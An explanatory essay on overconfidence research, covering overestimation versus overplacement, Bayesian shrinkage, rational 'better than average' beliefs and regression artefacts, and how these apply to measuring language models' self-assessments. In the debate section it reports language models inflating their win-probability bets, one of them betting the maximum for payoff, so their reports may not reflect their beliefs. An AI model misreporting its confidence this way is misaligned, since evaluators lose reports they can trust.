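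Averaged over the three difficulty levels, the mean estimate of one's own score was 5.36 both before and after the quiz, which is what the law of total expectation predicts if the quizzes were about as hard as participants thought they would be. But the mean estimate for the other person rose from 5.36 to 5.79. In the theory, both estimates respond to the same surprise, so if one doesn't move on average, the other shouldn't either. The result is a net underplacement of about 0.3 points, most of it from hard quizzes, where participants greatly overrated everyone else. Unequal shrinkage explains the reversal between easy and hard quizzes well, but it doesn't explain this net underplacement.

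It also does not explain why participants were too sure of their estimates. The ranges they considered about 90% likely to contain the true score did so 73% of the time. Practice made little difference to their estimation errors, which showed no steady trend over the 18 rounds. Moore and Healy had doubted that feedback would help much, because experience can correct little in an estimate that is already the best one available.

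The correlation between overestimation and overplacement changes sign depending on whether one compares people or quizzes. Within a single quiz, people who overestimated themselves more also tended to overplace themselves more, with an average correlation of 0.29. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation was −0.64. Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, reproduced the reversal with 5,000 simulated cases in which self-estimates tracked the truth better than estimates of others did. The correlation was 0.25 across all cases and −0.98 after they averaged the estimates at each level of true score. The correlation across individuals is positive simply because a high self-estimate raises both measures. An evaluator who pools many AI systems on one benchmark could therefore find that overestimation and overplacement go together, even if every system fits Moore and Healy's theory.

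### A replication with bets

*Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance* (Grieco and Hogarth, 2008) tested the theory with bets and found mixed results. Participants recruited on a university campus in Barcelona answered 20 questions, each with two options in the easy version or five in the hard version, and then estimated their scores. They also made six choices between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and one whose chance equalled their percentile in the group. Someone who thinks she is in the top half should bet on her percentile. If a group neither overplaces nor underplaces itself, its members will bet on their percentile in an average of three of the six choices.

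After learning their scores, participants made the six choices again. The table shows three of the four experiments.

| Experiment and quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Bets on own rank before learning score | Bets on own rank after learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, hard | 8.36 | 10.76 | 3.16 | 1.72 |
| 1, easy | 13.52 | 11.67 | 2.63 | 3.78 |
| 3, hard | 7.37 | 10.93 | 3.26 | 2.11 |
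| 3, easy | 13.92 | 11.42 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| 4, hard | 8.13 | 9.90 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 4, easy | 13.62 | 11.92 | 1.59 | 2.85 |

Overestimation on hard quizzes and underestimation on easy ones appeared every time, but the predicted placement pattern didn't appear in the bets people made before they knew their scores. In experiment 1, neither group's average differed significantly from three, and the small difference between the groups was the opposite of what was predicted. Grieco and Hogarth suggest that people may have assumed they were about average, which is easier than working out how others did. 76% rated their skill as similar to that of their peers.

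This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. According to the theory, placement depends on how much people's estimates of their own scores surprise them, and the two groups here gave almost equal estimates. In experiment 1, their estimates differed by less than a point, although their actual scores differed by five. In Moore and Healy's experiment, estimates after easy and hard quizzes differed by seven points on a ten-point scale. Once Grieco and Hogarth's participants learned their real scores, those with the hard quiz bet on themselves less and those with the easy quiz more, as the theory predicts.

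In experiment 2, participants chose bets before the quiz and again after it, without learning their scores. Half bet on their own rank, and their bets changed little. The other half bet on the rank of a randomly chosen person. They had no reason to change their bets, since that person was as likely to be above the middle as below it, yet those who took the easy quiz raised their average bet from 2.69 to 3.46. This departs from Bayesian reasoning, though it involved only 13 people.

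Experiment 3 replaced the 50% gamble with one whose chance of winning matched the participant's true percentile. People in the top half mostly chose the gamble with the known chance, while people in the bottom half mostly bet on their own rank. Both groups acted as if they ranked closer to the middle than they did, which is what shrinkage produces.

In experiment 4, participants ranked four options, including a sure payment, and they avoided betting on themselves whichever quiz they had taken. They knew the same things about themselves and others as in experiment 1, so the format must have affected their choices. The published version, *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance* (2009), adds a fifth experiment and reports the same mixed results.

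People can bet on themselves for reasons other than a belief about their rank. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated a 2005 experiment in which people voted on whether a test or a die roll should decide who got a bonus. In the original, most people facing a hard test for real money chose the die. Nearly three quarters of Protte's participants chose the test, and their reasons included wanting control and having opinions about what a bonus should reward. Asking people for expected scores, as Moore and Healy did, avoids these problems. It also avoids the statistical problem that most members of a group can reasonably rate themselves above its median.

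### Which way the asymmetry runs in a language model

A person who has just taken a quiz knows more about her own answers than about anyone else's. A language model may have more information about others' performance than about its own. Its training text can include exam results, benchmark scores and accounts of typical mistakes for people and older models, but nothing about how this model performs, because the text predates the finished model. Unless a developer adds a record of its results, the model also has no information about how it did on earlier questions.

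The theory also applies when the agent knows more about the other than about itself. Suppose the agent has a noisy signal of the other's score on a quiz and none of its own, with the same prior and variances as before. It moves its estimate for the other by three quarters of the surprise and its estimate for itself by half. If it has equally good signals of both scores, the two estimates move together.

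| Score the agent has a signal about | Average score on quiz | Own estimate | Estimate for the other | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 9 | 8 | 7 | −1 | +1 |
| Its own | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| The other's | 9 | 7 | 8 | −2 | −1 |
| The other's | 1 | 3 | 2 | +2 | +1 |
| Both | 9 | 8.3 | 8.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | +0.7 | 0 |

An agent that knows others better than itself still underestimates itself on easy quizzes and overestimates itself on hard ones, but its placement errors reverse, so it thinks it did worse than others on easy quizzes and better on hard ones. A language model that claims to beat others on exactly the tasks it is bad at could therefore be making the best use of poor information about itself, even though it would look vain.

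This reversal requires evidence about the particular agent in the comparison, or a reason for the model to think the group's results are only a rough guide to its own. Knowing a lot about the group isn't enough. If a model has read that AI systems average 30% on a test and considers itself typical, it should expect 30% both for itself and for a randomly chosen system, so it won't misplace itself.

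A model's training text can also give it the wrong prior. Suppose the model bases its prior for itself on older, weaker systems, and this prior is 2 points too low. If it has a signal only of the other's score, each of its self-estimates would be the full 2 points lower than in the table. In addition to any shrinkage, it would underrate itself by the same amount on easy and hard quizzes, whereas the effect of unequal shrinkage changes sign between them.

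A model has some evidence about itself. It can attempt a question, and its internal activity may indicate whether it knows the answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether this lets a model predict its own accuracy better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which questions each of the two would get right on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Without seeing the answers, the two were about equally good at predicting each model's results. When they could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to its greater knowledge of the subject matter.

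A track record helped more in predicting whether a model would answer correctly than being that model did. Xiao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the combined results of eight models. The resulting model predicted each model's right and wrong answers more accurately than a copy trained on that model's results alone, by 2.2 percentage points on average. A newly trained model has no history of results, so it lacks the kind of information that proved useful.

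In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each probe read either that model's internal activity on reading the question or another model's. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On the full test sets, the probes that read a model's own activity did little or no better than the best probe that read another model's. When the researchers kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, reading the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

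In Moore and Healy's terms, the full test sets mostly measure S, the difficulty that all models face, which any capable model can judge from the question. L, the part specific to one model, matters on questions where models differ, and on those questions Ashuach and colleagues found some private knowledge of facts. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If L varies so little compared with S, even very unequal knowledge will produce only small placement errors, because overplacement is proportional to vL/V.

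These results place the tested models near the bottom rows of the table, where knowledge of self and other is about equal and shrinkage causes little or no misplacement. That conclusion is tentative because all of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a trained predictor, like any probe, may pick up information that doesn't reach the model's own reports. For traits other than accuracy, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' reports about themselves predict their behaviour no better than their reports about AI in general.

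### Estimates for experts and laypeople

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, adapted Moore and Healy's experiment to three models from 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o). They used physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level, in groups of ten. To get a self-estimate, they showed a model one group and asked how many of the questions it could answer correctly. They collected the answers in a separate prompt because the models were more overconfident when they answered and estimated in the same prompt.

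From the question set GPT-4o found easiest to the one it found hardest, its accuracy fell by 57 percentage points, but its estimate of that accuracy fell by only 46. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but GPT-4o also overestimated itself on all nine sets, including those where it got about 95% right. Averaged across the sets, it expected to get 80.1% right and got 68.5%. If it had shrunk its estimates toward a prior that fitted these questions, it would have underestimated itself on the easy sets. Either its prior suited easier questions, or its reports were distorted.

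For comparisons with others, Xu and colleagues asked the models about an expert, a layperson and a randomly chosen person. They report that all three models showed overplacement toward experts and underplacement toward laypeople. Readers who know Moore and Healy's definition will take this the wrong way round, because Xu and colleagues reverse the sign. Their score is:

(confidence in the other − the other's accuracy) − (confidence in self − own accuracy)

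Moore and Healy subtract the error about the other from the error about oneself, while Xu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. Suppose a model predicts a score of 60% for itself and 80% for an expert, and both score 50%. Xu and colleagues' measure gives 30 − 10, or +20, which they call overplacement. Moore and Healy's gives 10 − 30, or −20, which is underplacement. So by Moore and Healy's original definition, the models underplaced themselves relative to experts and overplaced themselves relative to laypeople. Llama 3 and GPT-4o also overplaced themselves relative to a randomly chosen person, while Claude 3 was close to neutral.

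The larger problem is that no expert or layperson took the test. To get the confidence figure, the researchers described a person "A" with a given level of expertise and asked the model how many questions A could answer. To get the accuracy figure, they told the model that it was an expert or a layperson and had it answer the questions. Its accuracy hardly changed with the role, because telling a model that it is a layperson doesn't remove its knowledge of physics.

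As a result, correct predictions can count as errors. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of physics questions right in every role, and real laypeople would get 30%. If the model predicts 70% for itself and 30% for a layperson, both predictions are correct, but the formula gives (30 − 70) − (70 − 70), or −40, which looks like a severe bias against laypeople. The study shows that these models expect experts to do better than laypeople, as real experts do, but not whether they expect too large a difference.

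In another part of the study, the models estimated their own performance while playing people of different races, genders and ages, so the estimate and the score belonged to the same role. Llama 3 and Claude 3 gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, with little change in accuracy. That difference can't come from each model's information about its own ability, which was the same throughout. The lower estimates might be distorted self-estimates, or the models might have been describing the characters they were told to play.

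### Testing with a real second agent

A proper test needs another agent with its own score. The evaluator could give two language models the same quizzes and ask each to predict both scores, or draw the other agent at random from a pool, as Moore and Healy did with people. Each model should give a probability for every possible score.

The timing of the evaluator's questions also matters. An estimate made before the model sees the quiz gives its prior. A second, made after it has answered, shows how much taking the quiz changed that estimate, and a third, made after it learns its score, shows what it infers about the other agent. Without the first estimate, the evaluator cannot tell whether the quiz was easier or harder than the model expected, and the theory's predictions depend on that.

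The strongest version would control what information the model has. After the quiz, the evaluator could give the model its own score on five randomly chosen questions, the other agent's score, or both. She would know exactly how noisy this feedback was, so she could calculate how far each estimate should move. If unequal knowledge is the cause, feedback about the model's own score should shift its placement errors toward the pattern at the top of the table, and feedback about the other agent should shift them toward the reversed pattern. If the errors stay the same whichever score the model is given, something else is causing them.

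In *An Unlucky Feeling*, Grossman and Owens (2010) gave participants noisy but unbiased feedback about their own quiz scores, while a control group judged someone else's score. On average, people judged others accurately but overestimated themselves, believing that their feedback had been unlucky. Grossman and Owens traced this to overconfident priors and found no bias in how people used the feedback. The same comparison would work for language models. If a model rates itself too favourably before any feedback, its prior is inaccurate. If the excess appears only when it updates, the model is treating evidence about itself differently from evidence about others.

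The quizzes need to vary widely in difficulty and cover subjects in which the two agents have different strengths, because if the agents don't differ in L, there is no difference for them to misjudge. Picking questions after seeing who got them right would be a mistake, because it would change the average scores that the agents were trying to predict.

Such a test also needs to be large. In Moore and Healy's data, overplacement on easy quizzes averaged 0.48 points, with a standard deviation of 2.59 from one quiz to the next. With that much variation, an evaluator would need about 230 independent quizzes at each level of difficulty to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. Comparing two similar models would probably take more quizzes, because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

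## When most can reasonably rate themselves above average

Even if 80% of a group's members rank themselves in its top half, they may all have used their evidence correctly. Only half can be in the top half, but more than half can each have a better than even chance of being there. Psychologists long treated surveys with such results as proof of overplacement, but Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that they prove very little.

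### Drivers who have not had an accident

An earlier version of the argument, *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), uses the example of a large population of drivers, divided equally into low, medium and high skill. Their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero, respectively. Drivers know these figures but not their own skill. After one period, each driver updates his beliefs about his skill based on whether he has caused an accident. In the last column, which is calculated from the others, the top half consists of all the high-skilled drivers and half of the medium-skilled ones.

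| | Share of drivers | Chance of high skill | Chance of medium skill | Chance of low skill | Chance of being in top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 60% | 56% | 33% | 11% | 72% |
| Accident | 40% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 17% |
| All drivers | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

The 60% without an accident should all rank themselves above average. Some of them are wrong about their rank, but none has reasoned incorrectly, and the whole population's beliefs are correct on average.

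Most people can reasonably rate themselves above average whenever mildly good news about ability is common. Suppose that ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a person of ability t passes a test with probability 0.7 + 0.2t. Then 80% of people pass, and each of them should put their chance of being in the top half at 53%. If the chance of passing is instead 0.1 + 0.2t, 80% fail and should rate themselves below average. Moore and Healy's theory gives a similar pattern, but only when people misjudge how hard the test is, whereas in this example everyone knows exactly how hard it is.

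Benoît and Dubra prove that any majority short of 100% can reasonably place themselves in the top half. This requires people to be unsure of their own skill, because if everyone knew their exact rank, no more than half could do so.

### How sure a majority can be

The mathematics limits how confident such a majority can be. Before any evidence arrives, a random member of the group has a 50% chance of being in the top half. By the law of total expectation, the members' later beliefs must also average 50%. If a fraction f of them put their chance at q or higher, they contribute at least f × q to that average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So:

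f × q ≤ 1/2

For example, 80% of a group of AI agents could report a 60% chance of being in the top half if the other 20% reported a 10% chance, because the average would be 50%. But 80% of them could not reasonably report 70% or more, because the average would be at least 56% even if the others all reported zero.

The same argument works for the top 30%, or any other top share y, if y replaces one half. Benoît and Dubra also prove the converse, that for any q above y, a rational population could produce any result within the limit. Results within the limit therefore neither show overplacement nor rule it out.

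By this standard, a much-cited 1981 survey by the psychologist Ola Svenson looks like weaker evidence of bias. Among his American drivers, 46% placed themselves in the top 20% for skill. If they meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, up to 40% could reasonably have said so, which leaves an excess of 6 points instead of 26. Among his Swedish drivers, 66% placed themselves in the top 40% for safety, which is below the limit of 80%.

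People may mean something else by such a ranking, though. Suppose someone gives himself a 45% chance of having an IQ of 80, a 45% chance of 110 and a 10% chance of 115. He is probably above the median of 100, but his expected IQ is 97, so he could fairly call himself either above or below average. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by asking for the probability that he is above the median.

The limit assumes that everyone starts from the same correct prior about how skill is spread across the group, interprets the evidence correctly, agrees on what counts as skill, and compares themselves with the group being tested. Even then, it holds only on average over the situations that the prior covers, so it can fail on a single quiz that is easier than expected.

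AI systems could easily fail to meet these assumptions. For example, if ten new models have read only about weaker predecessors, prior mismatch could lead each of them to report an 80% chance of being in the top half of the ten.

### Two experiments on easy quizzes

In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) looked for overplacement that this model cannot explain. They used easy quizzes of maths and logic puzzles, since people rank themselves highest on easy tasks. Their 2013 working paper describes both experiments in detail.

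In the first, 129 people saw sample questions and then, before taking the quiz, chose three times between a bet on their own rank and a draw with a known chance of winning. The prize was $10 either way.

| Bet on own rank | Chance of winning the draw | Bet on own rank (share) | Rational maximum | Bettors who really placed there | Rational minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 74% | 100% | Not given | 50% |
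| Top half | 60% | 64% | 83% | 55% | 60% |
| Top 30% | 50% | 52% | 60% | 33% | 50% |

The share of people who bet on themselves never exceeded the limit. The last two columns apply a stricter test, whether people's bets about their rank are calibrated. If everyone who bets on being in the top 30% has at least a 50% chance of being there, at least half of them should end up there. Only a third did, and Benoît and colleagues calculate that a rational group would do this badly less than 1% of the time. The shortfall in the middle row could easily be due to chance.

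The significant result depends partly on ties. The median score was 18 out of 20. The top 30% had 39 places, and 33 people who scored 19 tied for the last 18 of them, so the researchers had to divide those places proportionally. Participants who expected the quiz to separate good puzzle-solvers from very good ones may have misjudged the quiz rather than themselves.

In the second experiment, 74 students took a five-question practice quiz and then reported their chance of placing in the top half. The computer then drew a number at random. If a student's reported chance was higher than that number, she won a prize by placing in the top half. Otherwise, she won it with a probability equal to the number drawn. A student who wants only to win should report her true belief.

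Students gave themselves an average 67% chance of placing in the top half, when the average should have been 50%, or at most 52% after rounding. None of the 19 tests based on the f × q limit detected this. For example, the limit allows up to 62.5% of students to give themselves at least an 80% chance. Only 35% did, but just 58% of that group placed in the top half. An evaluator who collects full probabilities should therefore also check the average.

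Students with perfect practice scores predicted, on average, a 71% chance of placing in the top half, and 71% of them did. Those who got three or four questions right predicted almost as high a chance, but only about 39% of them placed in the top half. Shrinkage would also make predictions similar across practice scores, but it would pull them toward 50%.

Benoît and colleagues list several reasons why they may have overstated the effect. People may enjoy betting on themselves or want to look confident, and in the second experiment, exaggerating by 30 points cost less than 54 cents on average. Some students may not have understood the payment rule. The quizzes may have measured ability less well than people expected. They may also have been easier than expected, a problem the researchers tried to reduce by telling participants how earlier groups had scored. They conclude that it remains unclear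 how common overplacement is, and note that two of four other sound tests found it.

*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022), a later experiment with 610 people, found that the enjoyment of betting on oneself strongly affects what people report. One group had the same payment rule, and its average report was 64.2%. For the other group, a bet on the participant's own results in an earlier memory task replaced the random draw, so participants were betting on themselves either way. That group's average was 54.5%, which implies that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence was deliberate overreporting. If the same share applied to the 17-point excess in the 2015 experiment, at most about 5.5 points would be mistaken belief.

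### When both debaters expect to win

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances must sum to 100%. Over many debates, average confidence should therefore be 50%, and an evaluator can check this without knowing who won.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models. These included OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now superseded. The researchers assigned each model a side on one of six policy motions, such as whether G20 countries should share a carbon market. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The models wrote their openings without seeing the opponent's. In later rounds, they could read everything except the opponent's speech from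 the same round.

In further runs of 60 debates, each model debated a copy of itself and was told so in every run except the last one in the table.

| Opponent and instructions | Opening confidence | Closing confidence | Debates with both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the chance of winning stated as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
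| A copy, with public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, with a prompt to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% | Not given |
| A copy, described as a highly skilled debater | 63.9% | 70.6% | Not given |

In a single debate, both sides can be more than 75% confident if they have different information, although Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible. Benoît and Dubra give the example of two rival firms that each take a private test, which the better firm always passes and the worse firm passes half the time. Half the time both pass, and each should then believe it has a two-thirds chance of being the better firm.

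If debaters are calibrated, there is a limit to how often both sides can be confident of winning. Call a side confident if it puts its chance of winning at q or higher. Calibrated estimates from the two sides sum to 1 on average, so there can be at most 1/q confident sides per debate on average, and at most a fraction 1 − q of them lose. Every debate between two confident sides produces a confident loser, so both sides can be confident in at most (1 − q)/q of debates. At 75% confidence, the limit is one third. The 61.7% in the main run is far above this limit, but the 35.0% and 33.3% in the runs against copies are not clearly above it.

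Average confidence is better evidence in the runs where each model debated a copy of itself. In the main run, each model might have underestimated its opponents, which would be a prior mismatch. That explanation doesn't apply when a model had been told it was facing a copy, yet average opening confidence was still 14 points too high. An advantage for one side of the motion cannot explain this either. A panel of AI judges awarded the Opposition 71.7% of the main debates, but if the right confidence for Opposition debaters is 72%, it is 28% for Proposition debaters, and the average is still 50%.

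The rise in confidence during the debates is a separate problem. A good speech should raise one side's chance of winning by as much as it lowers the other's, and neither side should expect its confidence to rise on average. In the main run, average confidence rose by 10 points. Asking models to consider why their opponent could win cut the rise to 3 points, from 11 in ordinary debates against copies of themselves.

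When the prompt stated the 50% chance, opening confidence averaged exactly 50%, but individual models ranged from 36% to 57%. About half of the later rise came from two models that opened below 50%, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max. In a run with four rounds instead of three and only five of the models, opening confidence averaged 49.7%. Prasad and Nguyen attribute this figure to the choice of models, but the same five averaged about 73% in the main run. Something else must have changed their reports, so the opening figures may depend heavily on the set-up.

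### Whether the models believed their bets

Perhaps the debaters were arguing for their side rather than reporting a belief. The researchers assigned the sides, and the speech templates had sections on why the debater would win. Other debate studies use stronger instructions to advocate. For example, the prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes winning the primary objective and forbids debaters to concede.

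The betting rules also gave models a reason to misreport their chances of winning. Prasad and Nguyen describe a system in which the winner receives both bets and the loser forfeits its own. If the winner gets its own bet back and gains only the other side's, betting more never helps. If the winner also gains an amount equal to its own bet, a debater with a better than even chance should bet 100. Neither version rewards reporting the true probability. One model debating a copy of itself decided to "bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend".

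Such openly strategic betting seems to have been uncommon. Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each bet with the debater's private reasoning, and it judged 3.1% of bets in the main run to be too high. Even if each of those were inflated by 50 points, they would add less than 2 points to the average. In the private runs against a copy, it judged about 12% of bets to be too high. But the private reasoning could itself be advocacy, since the debater wrote it while arguing a case, and more than half of it contained no numerical estimate to compare with the bet.

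The run with public bets might have shown whether the models were posturing, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text says that these models did not receive the 50% figure, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes it. If they did receive it, making bets public raised opening confidence from 50% to 63.5%, which would be good evidence of posturing. If they did not, publicity made almost no difference.

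Models can also remain confident without being assigned a side to defend. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated their own answers to questions about cause and effect, and models that defended their original answer did not lower their confidence after criticism. This is weaker evidence of distortion, because a model may be right to dismiss a bad objection.

The debates therefore show that the models reported chances that were too high, but not whether their underlying estimates were also too high. To find out, an evaluator could first measure what a model believes about the motion, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) did to compare models arguing for and against their prior beliefs. For each debater, she could then give the transcript available to it to a fresh copy of the model that has no side to argue, and ask both, under a proper scoring rule, for the debater's chance of winning.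 If the debater's estimate is higher, she could increase the penalty for error. If the gap then closes, that would point to advocacy. If it persists, that would suggest either that arguing a side had changed the estimate itself or that the model stays in role whatever the penalty.

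## Why confidence looks too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones

Psychologists who grouped people's probability judgments by the true probability mostly found underconfidence, while those who grouped them by the stated probability mostly found overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* that both results can come from the same data if people's judgments are sound but contain some random error.

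### Sorting by accuracy and sorting by confidence

Regression to the mean can make confidence look too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. Suppose a model's accuracy and confidence both average 75% across many families of tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5. Families that are one standard deviation above average on one measure will then average only half a standard deviation above on the other. The model therefore looks underconfident on families where it gets 85% right, because its confidence there averages 80%. If we instead group families by confidence, it looks overconfident on those where it states 85%, because it gets only 80% right. Both patterns reverse for families below the average.

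A rational estimator with equally good information would produce only one of these patterns. Its estimates would shrink toward 75%, giving them a standard deviation of 5 points, half that of the true accuracies.

| | Noisy report (standard deviation 10) | Best estimate (standard deviation 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence where accuracy is 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Confidence where accuracy is 65% | 70% | 72.5% |
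| Accuracy where confidence is 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy where confidence is 65% | 70% | 65% |

The best estimate has the larger hard–easy effect, yet it is right on average at every level of confidence. The size of the effect is therefore a poor measure of bias. A better measure is the slope you get by sorting by confidence and seeing how much accuracy changes for each point of confidence. This slope is 1 for the best estimate and 0.5 for the noisy report. A slope below 1 means confidence varies more than the model's information justifies, and a slope above 1 means it varies less.

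Random error distorts a report, but not consistently in one direction, so like shrinkage it cannot explain overconfidence across a full set of tasks. Harvey (1997) complained that researchers who explain overconfidence as regression seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

### The Dunning–Kruger plot

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning divided people into quarters by test score and plotted each quarter's average score and average self-rating as percentile ranks. The lowest scorers overrated themselves by far the most. The usual explanation is that people who lack a skill also can't tell that they lack it.

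Sorting people by score, as the plot does, must produce some of this pattern through regression. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) describes a demonstration with 1,154 fictional people, each given a random test score and a random self-rating. Self-ratings average about 50 in every quarter of the score ranking, but the true rank of people in the bottom quarter averages 12.5, so they appear to overrate themselves by about 37.5 points.

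Real people's ratings look only a little different from random ones. When Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked people to estimate their own IQ percentile, the bottom quarter's estimates averaged 63 and the top quarter's averaged 70. The table compares these figures with random ratings and treats each quarter's rank among the participants as its true rank.

| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
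|---|---|---|
| True rank | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Error with random self-ratings | +37.5 | −37.5 |
| Error in Clearer Thinking's data | +50.5 | −17.5 |
| Difference | +13 | +20 |

Random data reproduce about 75% of the error in the lowest-scoring quarter. The rest is an upward shift that is at least as large in the top quarter, so it is not evidence that low scorers particularly lack insight.

Low scorers can still be making real errors. In the random data, nobody has any self-knowledge, and people at the bottom do rate themselves far too high. But the plot would look the same if everyone had sensibly answered "50" because they had no idea how they ranked. Those people would be off by 29 points (the root-mean-square error), compared with 41 points for people who rated themselves at random. Sorting by self-rating would distinguish the two groups, since random raters who say 90 have an average rank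 of only 50. IASE, an association of statistics educators, gives the same advice for evaluating any prediction: plot what happened against what was predicted.

Critics of the effect, writing in The Psychologist, point out that regression is worst when researchers use the same test score to sort people and to judge their self-ratings. Someone may be in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck, which also makes her self-rating look too high. Researchers can avoid this by sorting people by their scores on half of the questions and comparing their self-estimates with their scores on the other half.

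For example, suppose the average score is 50% on both halves of a test, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5 between the halves. People who score 30% on the odd-numbered questions will average 40% on the even-numbered ones. If they know their own skill exactly, they will predict 40% for the even half, which is 10 points above their odd-half score but matches their even-half average. If they know nothing about their skill, they will predict 50%, which is 20 points too high against the odd half and 10 points too high against the even half. Comparing predictions with the even half instead of the odd half therefore removes the 10 points due to luck in each case. The 10 points that remain for people without self-knowledge come from shrinkage, so even this better method cannot show that they reasoned badly.

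A defence of the effect, also in The Psychologist and from the side of the original study, argues that other evidence avoids regression. It gives the example of a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 of whom failed. A fixed pass mark does avoid the problems of ranking people by score. But 62% of the class passed, so a student with no idea how she had done should have thought she had probably passed. For that reason alone, all 36 could have wrongly thought they had passed. To show that low scorers have less insight, researchers would need to find that these people's estimates track their performance less closely than other people's do. PsyPost reports that the lowest scorers are not markedly worse at this.

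### Code models in 37 programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) looks for the same pattern in six language models, all now superseded, including GPT-4o, o1 and the small models Mistral 7B and Phi-3. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The study concludes that weaker models overrate themselves more than stronger ones do, and that models are most overconfident on questions about rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon.

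The study uses the same answers to sort the languages and to measure overconfidence. This matters less than it would for people taking a short quiz, because most of the languages had about 1,000 questions. The sampling error in accuracy is roughly 1.5 points for those languages and only about 5 points for Ceylon, which had 90 questions. Sorting the languages with half the questions and measuring overconfidence with the other half would therefore remove little of the pattern.

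The confidence measures are a bigger problem. One was a probability that the model stated with each answer. For the other, the researchers showed a model pairs of questions, asked which it was more confident of answering, converted its choices into chess-style ratings, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. These ratings show which questions a model finds easier, but not how many it expects to get right. Two models could rank the questions identically and both have an average rating of 0.5, even if one gets 90% right and the other 30%. Subtracting accuracy from that average would make the better model look 40 points underconfident and the worse one 20 points overconfident. The study's suggestion that stronger models become underconfident is based on this comparison.

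Its main correlations don't support the conclusion either. They measure overestimation as stated confidence minus the rescaled rating, which leaves out accuracy. This difference correlates positively with true performance, and the paper describes overestimation as higher where performance is higher. That is the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The tables also give identical results for the 37 languages and the six models, including the p-value of 0.000000018. That value fits a rank correlation of 0.775 across 37 languages, but with six models the p-value would be about 0.07.

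The plots of stated confidence are better evidence. They show that confidence fell less than accuracy in languages the models handled badly. Shrinkage would produce this if the models couldn't tell which languages would give them trouble, but a model can usually recognize a question about COBOL, and it could have learned that it writes COBOL badly. An evaluator could group the languages by popularity, which doesn't depend on the models' scores, and check whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does. The study reports correlations between popularity rankings and perceived performance, but these don't show how far confidence or accuracy fell. The study doesn't rule out that the whole effect is statistical.

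### Questions that mislead

The choice of questions can also make an estimator look overconfident. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that quiz writers favour surprising facts. For example, people often guess that the more famous of two cities is larger, and this rule works for most pairs. It fails for San Jose and Seattle, because Seattle is more famous but San Jose has more people. A quiz full of such pairs will make people look overconfident, even if their confidence matches how often the rule usually works.

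Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this by reviewing 130 sets of results on two-option questions. In 35 of them, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all pairs of large German cities. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% on the randomly drawn questions and 64% on the others. Overconfidence was therefore 1 point on the randomly drawn questions and 9 points on the others.

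Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that random questions are easier, and that the difference in overconfidence was just the hard–easy effect. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared random and hand-picked sets on which people got the same share right, 65% on average. Overconfidence was still 10 points for the hand-picked questions, compared with 5 for the random ones. How questions are selected therefore matters apart from their difficulty, though it did not account for all the overconfidence.

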